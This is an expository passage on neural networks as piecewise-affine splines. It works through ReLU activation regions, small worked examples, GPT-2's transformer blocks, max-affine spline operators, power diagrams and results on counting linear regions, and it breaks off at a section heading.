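# Neural networks as piecewise-affine splines, and whether trained transformers behave as region-specific linear maps

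## What does it mean for a neural network to be piecewise affine?

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying, adding, and applying a few simple nonlinear operations. It is *piecewise affine* if its input space divides into regions and, inside each region, the output equals one fixed matrix times the input plus one fixed vector. Every network whose only nonlinear operation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU, defined below) is piecewise affine, however many layers it has. Mathematicians call continuous piecewise-affine functions affine splines, and theory from the past decade uses this connection to study what networks compute. Today's language models are transformers, and some of their parts are not piecewise affine. It is an open question how far a trained transformer behaves as if each kind of input had its own linear map.

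### Units, layers and on/off states

A *vector* is a list of numbers, such as x = (x₁, x₂), or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Multiplying a vector by a matrix A gives a new vector whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones, with the weights for each new entry taken from one row of A. The function Ax is linear. Adding a fixed vector b shifts the output and gives an *affine map*, Ax + b, though much of the literature calls both "linear". The graph of an affine function with two inputs and one output is a flat sheet, possibly tilted.

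A *unit*, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and applies an activation function to the result. One such function is ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A *layer* is a set of units that take the same inputs. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, 2024) writes a layer as σ(Wz + b), where z is the input, W holds one row of weights per unit, b holds the biases and σ is the activation function. A deep network is a chain of layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

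A ReLU unit is *on* when its weighted sum plus bias is above zero, and *off* otherwise. The inputs where this total is exactly zero form the boundary between on and off, which is a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and a flat surface called a hyperplane with more. The weights determine the boundary's orientation, and the bias shifts it. A blog post by the trading firm Jane Street shows the graph of one unit over the plane as a sheet creased along a line, lying flat on one side and sloping upward on the other.

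The *activation pattern* of an input assigns 1 to every unit that is on and 0 to every unit that is off. A *region* is the set of all inputs that share a pattern. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call the pattern a spline code and the region a polytope.

### A network with two units

Two inputs and two ReLU units are enough to show all of this at work:

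f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The first unit is on where x₁ + x₂ > 1, which is the region above the line through (0, 1) and (1, 0). The second unit is on where x₁ > x₂, which is the region below the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The two lines cross at right angles at (½, ½) and cut the plane into four wedges, one for each activation pattern.

| Pattern | Wedge | Map in that wedge | Sample point | Value of f there |
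|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | right | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | (2, 0) | 1 − 2·2 = −3 |
| (1, 0) | top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1, 2) | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | bottom | −2x₁ + 2x₂ | (0, −1) | 0 − 2·1 = −2 |
| (0, 0) | left | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 − 0 = 0 |

We get the map for a wedge by dropping the units that are off and collecting terms. In the right-hand wedge both units are on, so f is (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2(x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. At (2, 0) this is −2 + 0 − 1 = −3, the same value we get by computing the network unit by unit.

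*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) represents the striking-out as a diagonal matrix D with the activation pattern on its diagonal. In this example, the layer's weights W have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), its biases are b = (−1, 0), and the output weights are v = (1, −2), so f(x) = vD(Wx + b). Only the ones and zeros in D change from wedge to wedge, and once D is fixed, f is an affine function of x.

The four maps also have to agree where they meet. On the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂ = t, the right-hand map gives −t + 3t − 1 = 2t − 1 and the top map gives t + t − 1, which is the same. Further down the diagonal, the bottom map gives −2t + 2t = 0, which matches the left map. On the other line, x₂ = 1 − x₁, the right and bottom maps both equal 2 − 4x₁, and the top and left maps are both zero. The maps would agree whatever the weights, because a ReLU unit switches on or off where its output is zero. For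 example, crossing the diagonal adds or removes the term −2(x₁ − x₂), which is zero on the diagonal. The function's slope can therefore change at a boundary, but its value doesn't jump.

Some papers define regions by the maps instead of the activation patterns. *AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the largest connected sets on which the network is affine. For f, both definitions give the same four wedges. They would differ if the output weight −2 were 0, because the diagonal would still separate two activation patterns but the map would be the same on both sides.

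### Why "spline"

In general, a spline is a function made of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. *SplineCam* (2023), which introduced a method for drawing a network's regions, gives the usual condition that pieces of degree D must have matching derivatives up to order D − 1 where they meet. Affine pieces have degree 1, so only their values must match there.

One dimension is the easiest place to see it. Take

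g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

To the left of 0, every unit is off and g is zero. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is on, and the graph rises with slope 1. At 1 the second unit turns on and lowers the slope by 2, so the graph falls with slope −1 until it reaches zero at 2. The third unit turns on there and raises the slope by 1, so the graph stays flat at zero. The result is a tent made of four straight pieces joined at three points, which spline theory calls knots. Each unit contributes one knot. Its bias sets the knot's position, and its output weight sets how sharply the graph bends there.

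A deep network does the same over many input dimensions. The intervals between knots become the regions of an irregular tiling, and the straight segments become affine maps. According to Balestriero and colleagues, the reason to build a spline this way is that choosing the best positions for freely movable knots is a hard combinatorial problem even in one dimension, and it is unclear how to extend the idea directly to two dimensions, let alone thousands. Training a network instead adjusts weights and biases in small steps, which shifts the tiling and the maps together.

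All of the network's affine maps come from one shared set of weights, and the maps of neighbouring regions must agree on the boundary between them. As Balestriero and colleagues point out, the network can therefore represent a much smaller class of functions than we would get by choosing each region's map independently.

### Inside a transformer block

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, released in 2019, is tiny by current standards and often used in experiments. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token in the text, it looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds information about the token's position. The result is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that position.

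The model then passes the stream through 12 blocks, and each block adds to it twice. In the layout that Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe for GPT-2, with h for the residual stream, the two steps are:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(Norm(h′))

After the last block, the model normalises the vector at the final position once more and multiplies it by another matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1.

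*Attention* is the only part that moves information between positions. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each block. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one by comparing vectors derived from each and applying a softmax. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the head's output as a weighted sum, in which each position's vector is multiplied by a fixed matrix and by that position's attention weight. This would be a linear map if the weights were constant, but they depend on the text.

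*Normalisation* keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of the 768 entries, divides by their standard deviation, then scales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. This step isn't affine either, because it divides by a quantity that varies with the input.

The *feed-forward layer*, also called the MLP, processes each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where x is the normalised vector of 768 numbers, W₁ maps x to 3,072 hidden units, and W₂ maps the result back to 768 numbers. This is the two-unit example on a larger scale. Each layer holds about 4.7 million parameters, and the twelve together make up a little under half of the 123.6 million that *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) lists for a GPT-2 of this size.

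GPT-2 uses GELU for σ, as *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) notes, so its feed-forward layer is not exactly piecewise affine. GELU is a smooth curve that resembles ReLU without the sharp corner, so its units have no exact off state. If σ were ReLU, as in the original 2017 transformer, the layer would be piecewise affine. Each of its 3,072 units would divide the 768-dimensional input space with one hyperplane, and each region would have a 768-by-768 matrix W₂DW₁ and a constant vector. Many newer models, including Llama 3, use gated units instead. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully cover transformers, but add that the networks it does cover are key building blocks inside them.

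### Perplexity and R²

Researchers in this area often replace part of a model with something simpler and test how much is lost. Two measures are very common.

*Perplexity* measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and one that gave equal probability to every token in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a perplexity of 50,257. On WikiText-103, a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia, Radford and colleagues report 37.50 for the smallest GPT-2 and 17.48 for the largest. Perplexities are comparable only when they are computed on the same text and averaged over the same unit, since averaging per word and averaging per token give different numbers.

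*R²* is the share of variance that an approximation explains. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the approximation's squared error to that of always guessing the mean. A perfect fit scores 1, and guessing the mean scores 0. The score can fall below 0 on data not used for fitting.

A high R² is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best straight-line fit to ReLU is x/2 + 1/4. This line misses the corner entirely, yet its R² is 0.8. Whether the unexplained fifth of the variance matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Measuring perplexity with the linear fit in place shows directly how much the replacement worsens the model's predictions.

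### What a matrix offers

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists incomplete explanations among its standing problems, in which an analysis may find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss the others. An affine map can be described completely. Standard linear algebra breaks a 768-by-768 matrix into at most 768 input directions, each with an output direction and a factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks it. These, together with the constant vector, account for everything the map does. The effects of input changes also add up, so in the right-hand wedge of the example, raising x₂ by 0.1 raises f by 0.3 from any starting point, as long as the input stays in the wedge.

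This fails when the input crosses a boundary. At (0.4, 0.2) only the second unit is on and f is −0.4. Doubling the input to (0.8, 0.4) should double the output to −0.8, but the first unit turns on and f is −0.6. Black and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier. When they scaled up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's answer switched to cheetah. Interpretability research often assumes that directions in activation space carry meaning, so scaling should change only the intensity. Black and colleagues proposed the region as a better basic object, because within one region the network is a fully linear subnetwork and its directions keep their meaning when scaled. Preto and Finger (2025), in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks*, also see rewriting a network as a list of regions with their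 linear functions as a possible path to interpretability, and they give an algorithm for the translation.

The difficulty is that the list of affine maps can be very long. Cheng and colleagues warn that nearly every input to a trained network may have its own activation pattern. Each input would then have its own exact explanation, with little to compare between inputs. Black and colleagues expect nearby regions to have similar maps, and therefore similar meanings. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because it only requires neighbouring maps to agree on their shared boundary, and their slopes across it can differ by any amount.

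## Why does a deep ReLU network apply exactly one affine map in each region?

In the two-unit network, we found the map for each wedge by dropping the units that were off. The same step works for any number of layers. Once every unit's on/off state is fixed, each layer is an affine map, and a composition of affine maps is affine. It takes a little more work to show that the inputs sharing one set of states form a single convex region.

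### Collapsing the layers

Number the layers from 1 to L and write z₀ for the input x. Layer ℓ first computes the sums u_ℓ = W_ℓ z_(ℓ−1) + b_ℓ. As in the two-unit example, ReLU(u_ℓ) = D_ℓ u_ℓ, where the diagonal matrix D_ℓ holds the layer's activation pattern. The last layer has no ReLU. With three layers, the output is

y = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

Multiplying out gives y = Ax + c, with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

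c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃

For L layers, the matrix is A = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁W₁. The offset c is b_L plus one term W_L D_(L−1) … W_(ℓ+1) D_ℓ b_ℓ for each hidden layer ℓ, which is that layer's bias vector multiplied by every matrix applied after it. If a classifier ends in a softmax, the formula gives the inputs to the softmax.

The D matrices in this formula depend on x, but they can take only finitely many values, and all inputs in a region have the same ones by definition. A and c are therefore constant across the region. The formula alone proves very little without this property, because we could also write x² as x times x and call the first factor an input-dependent matrix.

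### Why each region is a convex polytope

The inputs that produce a given activation pattern are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. A first-layer unit with weights w and bias b is on if w·x + b > 0 and off if w·x + b ≤ 0, and both conditions are linear inequalities in x. All inputs that satisfy the first layer's inequalities have the same D₁, so their second-layer sums are W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. These sums are affine in x, so the second layer's conditions are linear inequalities too. They fix D₂, which makes the third layer's sums affine, and the same argument applies to each layer up to the last hidden one.

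A network with N hidden units therefore gives N linear inequalities for each pattern. Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a hyperplane, and the inputs that satisfy all N form a convex polytope, which may be unbounded. Convexity means that the straight line between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. If the inequalities contradict each other, no input has that pattern.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a network with any piecewise linear activation function applies exactly one affine map in each region. In tests on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the regions' maps gave exactly the same predictions as the network for 600 test images in each of two tasks.

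The map is also unique, provided the region isn't flat in any direction. Such a region contains a small ball, and two affine functions that agree throughout a ball agree everywhere. The proof doesn't assume the network has been trained, so the theorem also holds for random weights.

### A boundary that bends

To see a second layer at work, feed the output f of the two-unit network into one more unit:

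p(x) = ReLU(f(x) + 0.5)

This unit's boundary is the set of points where f = −0.5. In the bottom wedge, f is −2x₁ + 2x₂, so the boundary is the line x₁ − x₂ = 0.25. In the right wedge, f is −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, so the boundary is the line x₁ = 3x₂ − 0.5. The two lines meet at (0.625, 0.375), on the first-layer boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1. The new boundary has slope 1 up to that point and slope ⅓ after it. In the top and left wedges, f is never negative, so the new unit is always on there.

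| Pattern (first layer, then new unit) | Where | Map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), 1 | right wedge, above the bent line | −x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.5 |
| (1, 1), 0 | right wedge, below the bent line | 0 |
| (1, 0), 1 | top wedge | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
| (0, 1), 1 | bottom wedge, above the bent line | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5 |
| (0, 1), 0 | bottom wedge, below the bent line | 0 |
| (0, 0), 1 | left wedge | 0.5 |

The boundary bends because a first-layer unit switches on at x₁ + x₂ = 1. This adds (1, 1) to the gradient of f, which changes from (−2, 2) to (−1, 3). The boundary is perpendicular to the gradient, so it turns when the gradient changes direction.

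*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that, except for a set of weights with probability zero, a deeper unit's boundary is a single hyperplane inside each region of the earlier layers. The boundary can therefore bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier unit. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that it does bend at every such crossing in fully connected networks where adjacent regions always have different maps. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) shows that for almost all weights the regions also fit together face to face, so the corner of one never touches the middle of another's side.

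In a deep network, one boundary can bend many times. Balestriero and colleagues give the example of a five-layer image classifier trained to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. Its decision boundary is a single hyperplane in the final layer, but it appears heavily folded when they trace it back through the other four layers to the input space.

### Activation regions and linear regions

The table has six activation patterns but only five different maps. The two regions below the bent line share a border and both have the zero map, so they form a single *linear region*, which is defined by its map instead of its activation pattern. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this happens when ReLU sets a whole layer to zero, as it does here. They also prove that for typical weights most activation regions have different maps, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are usually close.

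Linear regions don't have to be convex. If the new unit were ReLU(−f − 0.5) instead, it would be off everywhere above the bent line, and the four activation regions there would merge into one linear region with the zero map. That region contains (0, −0.2), where f is −0.4, and (2, 0.9), where f is −0.3, but not their midpoint (1, 0.35), where f is −0.95.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a linear region in the literature. The finest counts every activation pattern as a region, including patterns that occur only along a line or at a point. The coarsest groups all inputs that have the same affine map into one region, even if they lie in separate parts of the input space. For one network with six hidden units and two inputs, the finest definition gives seven regions and the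 coarsest gives three. Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in published papers to confusion between the definitions.

### Layers as max-affine splines

ReLU(u) is the larger of two affine functions, 0 and u. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *A Spline Theory of Deep Learning*, and its longer version *Mad Max*, build their account of deep networks on this observation. They define a *max-affine spline operator* (MASO) as a function whose every output is the largest of R affine functions of the input:

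z_k = max over r of (a_(k,r)·x + β_(k,r))

Here k numbers the outputs, and r numbers the affine functions competing for each output. Many standard operations have this form:

| Operation | R | Functions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, convolution, average-pooling | 1 | a single affine function |
| ReLU | 2 | 0 and u |
| Leaky ReLU | 2 | ηu and u, with η between 0 and 1 |
| Absolute value | 2 | −u and u |
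| Max-pooling | size of the block | the entries in the block |

A layer that applies an affine map and then one of these operations is also a MASO. Sigmoid and tanh are not MASOs because they are neither piecewise affine nor convex, but a MASO network can approximate them as closely as we like.

This form removes the problem of placing knots, because the regions follow from which affine function is largest at each input.

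A deep ReLU network is a chain of MASOs, and therefore a continuous piecewise-affine function, but the whole network is usually not a MASO. Each output of a MASO is the largest of several affine functions, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downward. The two-unit function f bends downward where its second unit switches on, because that unit has the output weight −2. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that a ReLU network is a MASO if every weight after the first layer is zero or positive.

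Their formula also covers skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. If the connection copies the input unchanged, the factor D_ℓW_ℓ in A becomes D_ℓW_ℓ + I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying out these factors gives a sum with one term for every route through the network, where a route goes either through or around each layer.

### Rows as templates

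In a classifier, each row of A belongs to one class, and the score for class j is the inner product of row j with the input, plus the offset for that class. The inner product is large when the input resembles the row, so Balestriero and Baraniuk call the row a *template*. Unlike the fixed templates of an ordinary linear classifier, these change from region to region. Row j is also the gradient of the score for class j with respect to the input. Researchers were already plotting this gradient as a "saliency map" to show which pixels mattered, and for a piecewise-affine network it is the exact slope of the score throughout the region.

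Balestriero and Baraniuk plotted templates for a picture of an airplane and for a handwritten 8. They saw a resemblance to the object in some templates and to its negative in others, while conceding that the templates can look rather incoherent. A more informative test was to drop the offset and classify by the inner products alone. They did this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes:

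| How they trained the network | Test accuracy with offset | Test accuracy from templates alone |
|---|---|---|
| No biases, no batch normalisation | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Biases only | 78.5% | 66.5% |
| Biases and batch normalisation | 80.6% | 34.6% |

Batch normalisation recentres and rescales each unit's sum with constants that are fixed after training. A network trained without offsets classifies well using its templates alone. The most accurate network loses more than half its accuracy without the offset, so its templates leave much of how it decides unexplained.

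The two researchers also worked out the best templates for an idealised network in which A could be set freely for each training image, subject to a limit on A's size. The template for the correct class would be a scaled copy of the image, and every other template would be a smaller, negative copy. With ten classes, the correct template would be nine times as large as each of the others. Such a network would have memorised its training images. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the larger of two networks came closer to this arrangement. In real networks, however, A cannot be set freely because of how they build their maps.

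### Regions as a power diagram

The largest of several affine functions is also the answer to a nearest-centre problem. For one unit, expanding the squared distance ‖x − a_r‖² gives

a_r·x + β_r = ½‖x‖² − ½(‖x − a_r‖² − ‖a_r‖² − 2β_r)

The term ½‖x‖² is the same for every r, so the largest affine function is the one with the smallest value of ‖x − a_r‖² − (‖a_r‖² + 2β_r). This is the rule for a *power diagram*, which assigns each point to the centre with the smallest squared distance minus that centre's weight. The centres are the slopes a_r, and their weights are ‖a_r‖² + 2β_r, which are different from the network's weights.

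Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, prove that a whole layer also divides its input space into a power diagram. In a ReLU layer, the centre for a pattern is the sum of the weight rows of the units that are on. Its weight is the squared length of that sum plus twice the sum of those units' biases. For the first layer of our example, this gives:

| Pattern | Centre | Weight |
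|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The point (2, 0) has squared distances 0, 2, 2 and 4 from these centres. Subtracting the weights leaves −2, 2, 0 and 4. The first value is the smallest, so the point belongs to pattern (1, 1), the right wedge, as before.

Later layers subdivide these cells. Inside one first-layer cell, the second layer's input is an affine function of x, so the second layer cuts the cell with its own power diagram. In our example, the new unit's "on" centre is (−1, 3) in the right wedge and (−2, 2) in the bottom wedge, with weight 9 in both. The "off" centre is (0, 0) with weight 0. Setting the "on" and "off" values equal in each wedge recovers the two halves of the bent line.

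These centres are not typical points in their regions. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues found that, in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the centres moved away from their regions in deeper layers.

### Many maps from one set of weights

The four centres in the table come from two weight rows, so they are the corners of a parallelogram, and any three of them determine the fourth. The maps of the two-unit network are related in the same way. The right wedge's map, −x₁ + 3x₂ − 1, is the sum of the top wedge's map, x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the bottom wedge's map, −2x₁ + 2x₂.

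The constraint is much tighter in a large layer. A feed-forward layer the size of those in GPT-2 Small, with ReLU in place of GELU, has 3,072 units and therefore 2³⁰⁷² conceivable patterns, though many of them need not occur. An unrestricted affine map from 768 numbers to 768 numbers has 590,592 entries. The layer has 4.7 million parameters, which is only enough to store about eight unrelated maps, and every region's map has to be built from those same parameters.

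The matrix W₂DW₁ is the sum, over all units that are on, of each unit's column of W₂ times its row of W₁. If two regions differ only in whether one unit is on, their matrices differ by that unit's term. Any change to the input that leaves that unit's weighted input sum unchanged therefore has the same effect on the output in both regions.

Even the parameters overstate the freedom. Rolnick and Körding note that we can multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's function. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) works through a small case with one input, two hidden units, a ReLU on the output and seven parameters:

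ReLU(ReLU(2x − 5) + ReLU(−x + 4) + 1)

Its graph has three straight pieces, with slopes −1, 1 and 2, which meet at x = 2.5 and x = 4. A continuous function with three pieces normally has six adjustable numbers: two knots, three slopes and one height. The network has at most five because, near these parameter values, the middle slope must equal the sum of the outer two. Both hidden units are on in the middle piece, and only one is on in each outer piece.

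Rolnick and Körding prove that, under certain conditions, the boundaries alone determine the weights and biases of every hidden layer, apart from the order of the units and the rescaling just described. One condition is that the boundaries of any two connected units intersect. The weight between the two units can then be calculated from how much one boundary bends where it meets the other. Our example fails this condition because the bent line never reaches the diagonal x₁ = x₂, so there is no bend from which to calculate the weight −2.

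The shared weights also mean that we generally cannot change the map in one region without changing the maps in others. Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues prove that changing one unit's parameters alters the centres and weights of many regions at once.

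## How many regions are there, and how are they arranged?

A layer of n ReLU units has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns. When the layer has more units than input dimensions, many of these patterns never occur, because n hyperplanes cannot cut the input space into 2ⁿ pieces.

### Counting the regions of one layer

Each unit in a single layer contributes one hyperplane, so we need to know how many pieces n hyperplanes can make of a d-dimensional space. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take the answer from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky. The number is at most

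r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. Hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position. In the plane, that means no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point. Random weights satisfy this with probability 1.

For the two lines of the two-unit network, the formula gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the four wedges. A third line in general position crosses the other two at two points, which cut it into three pieces. Each piece splits one wedge in two, so there are now 4 + 3 = 7 regions, and the formula also gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Three units have eight possible patterns, so one never occurs. It is the pattern found inside the triangle enclosed by the lines, but with every unit's state reversed.

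The same argument works in any dimension. The nth hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, so the earlier hyperplanes cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, and each piece adds one region.

### One token per region

A feed-forward layer in GPT-2 Small has n = 3,072 units and d = 768 inputs. If it used ReLU, the sum would give about 4.3 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions. The largest term is C(3072, 768), about 2.9 × 10⁷⁴⁸, and each term before it is about a third of the next, so the sum is about one and a half times the largest term. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the layer's inputs, which removes one dimension and leaves about 1.4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions that the inputs can reach.

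That is about one in 10¹⁷⁶ of the 2³⁰⁷² conceivable patterns, but still far more regions than any text could occupy. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would occupy at most one region in 10⁷³⁵.

Practically every token should sit alone in its region, apart from exact repeats of the same text. The number of regions alone doesn't prove this, since the tokens could all fall into a few of them. But two tokens share a region only if all 3,072 units agree on them. If each unit had just a 1% chance of disagreeing, independently of the others, the chance of full agreement would be 0.99³⁰⁷², or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and we would not expect a single matching pair among a million tokens. Real units are correlated, so this is only an illustration. The same arithmetic is behind Cheng and colleagues' warning that nearly every input may have its own pattern, in which case we could never fit a region's map from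 the tokens inside it.

### How depth can multiply regions

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, showed how quickly the count can grow with depth, using a sawtooth. We can build one from the tent function g in the section on splines. Squeeze it to fit between 0 and 1:

T(x) = g(2x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

T rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) runs from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) runs back from 1 to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the tent again in reverse. The graph of T(T(x)) therefore has two peaks and four straight pieces.

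Each further layer of three units doubles the number of pieces. Ten layers, with 30 units in total, give 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1. A network with one hidden layer gets at most one knot from each unit, so it would need at least 1,023 units for the same number of pieces.

A shallow network can also fail to approximate a function that a deeper network computes exactly. For every sufficiently large L, a theorem in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sawtooth function that a network can compute exactly with depth and unit count on the order of L². Any ReLU network with at most L layers and 2ᴸ units misses this function by at least 1/32 on average.

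A year before Telgarsky's paper, Montúfar and colleagues had already shown that the count can grow exponentially with depth for any number of inputs, by treating a layer as a way of folding space. With two inputs and 32 units, we can give 16 units to each input coordinate. Each group folds its coordinate into 16 strips, which makes a grid of 256 squares, and the layer maps all 256 onto the same square. Whatever pattern the later layers draw on that square then appears 256 times in the input space. If every layer has at least d units, the maximum number of regions is at least

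⌊n₁/d⌋ᵈ × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋ᵈ × r(n_L, d)

where n_ℓ is the number of units in hidden layer ℓ, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Three layers of 32 units with two inputs can therefore have at least 256 × 256 × 529 regions, or about 34.7 million. A single layer of 96 units has at most 4,657.

### Why typical networks have far fewer

These constructions need very particular weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, and most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change never removes a region. Weights close enough to the sawtooth's therefore keep its many regions, but random weights are unlikely to be that close.

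In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound for the average case. Take a network with N units in total and d inputs, where N is at least d, and draw its weights and biases at random. For any large enough cube in the input space,

average number of regions in the cube / volume of the cube ≤ (T·N)ᵈ / d!

Here T is a constant, unrelated to the tent function. The theorem requires that:

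- no two connections share a weight, and the weights have a continuous probability distribution
- the biases also have one, even when we know all the weights, and it isn't too concentrated around any value
- the gradient of each unit's input sum is moderate on average, at every input.

T depends only on the limits in the last two conditions. Depth doesn't appear in the formula except through them.

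The one-input case shows why. A unit adds a boundary wherever its input sum crosses zero. To cross many times, the sum has to rise and fall repeatedly, and the bias has to shift it so that these swings pass through zero. If the slopes are moderate and the bias is random, each unit adds only a few boundaries, whichever layer it is in. The bound doesn't limit the sawtooth in this way because the sawtooth's slopes double with every layer, reaching 1,024 after ten.

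Standard random initialisation keeps the gradients moderate in wide networks, but they may not stay moderate during training. So Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted the regions along straight lines through the input space. The count started very close to the number of units and stayed within a small factor of it for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The distance from an input to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

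Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for points in the plane, a task where having many regions should help. The networks started with about 4,608 regions, the number given by the formula N²/2 for N = 96 units. Memorising more points raised the count by only a small factor, and it stayed far below the 34.7 million regions that the same architecture can reach.

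None of this reduces the estimate for GPT-2. The theorem removes the exponential growth with depth, but a feed-forward layer has only one hidden layer, so Zaslavsky's count is exact for typical weights, and the input dimension is still in the exponent.

### Computing the regions exactly

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs by Stargalla and colleagues that counting regions exactly is intractable in general, even for shallow networks. Exact methods are therefore limited to small networks or a small part of the input space. They usually work layer by layer. Within each region formed by the earlier layers, the boundary of each unit in the next layer is flat, so the program finds which boundaries cross the region, splits the region along them, and repeats the process in each piece with the following layer.

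*SplineCam*, by Humayun and colleagues, finds the regions on a two-dimensional slice through the input space. The boundaries on the slice are line segments, and the program finds the regions by tracing closed loops in the graph of their intersections. For a single layer with 1,000 units and 8,002 inputs, it found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions.

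Humayun and colleagues used it to compare a fully connected network with a convolutional one, which applies the same weights at many positions in an image. The convolutional network had slightly fewer parameters but divided the same slice of MNIST's input space into 8,814 regions, compared with 318 for the fully connected network. Reusing a unit at many positions lets one set of weights cut the space many times. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem assumes that connections don't share weights, so it doesn't cover convolutional networks.

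A slice shows only the regions it passes through. *AffineLens*, the method of Wei and colleagues, handles the full input space for up to five inputs, within a box where every input lies between −1 and 1. It uses linear programming to decide which boundaries cross a region, then steps across them until it finds no new regions. Wei and colleagues present their results as evidence that depth increases the number of regions, but their deeper networks also have more units. We can separate the two by comparing networks with the same total:

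| Hidden layers | Total units | Regions, 3 inputs | Regions, 4 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 32 | 32 | 1,864 | 10,663 |
| 2 × 16 | 32 | 1,077 | 11,937 |
| 1 × 64 | 64 | 15,800 | 188,312 |
| 2 × 32 | 64 | 12,442 | 256,653 |
| 4 × 16 | 64 | 10,524 | 163,502 |

These counts come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but doubling the number of units changes the count far more than rearranging them into layers does, as Hanin and Rolnick's formula predicts. With a single layer of 64 units, going from two inputs to five raised the number of regions from 742 to 2,149,855.

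Skip connections made a clearer difference. Wei and colleagues trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points. A network with four skip connections had 21,263 regions after training, compared with 7,026 for the same network without them. Every transformer block has skip connections, though these experiments did not include transformers.

### How the regions fit together

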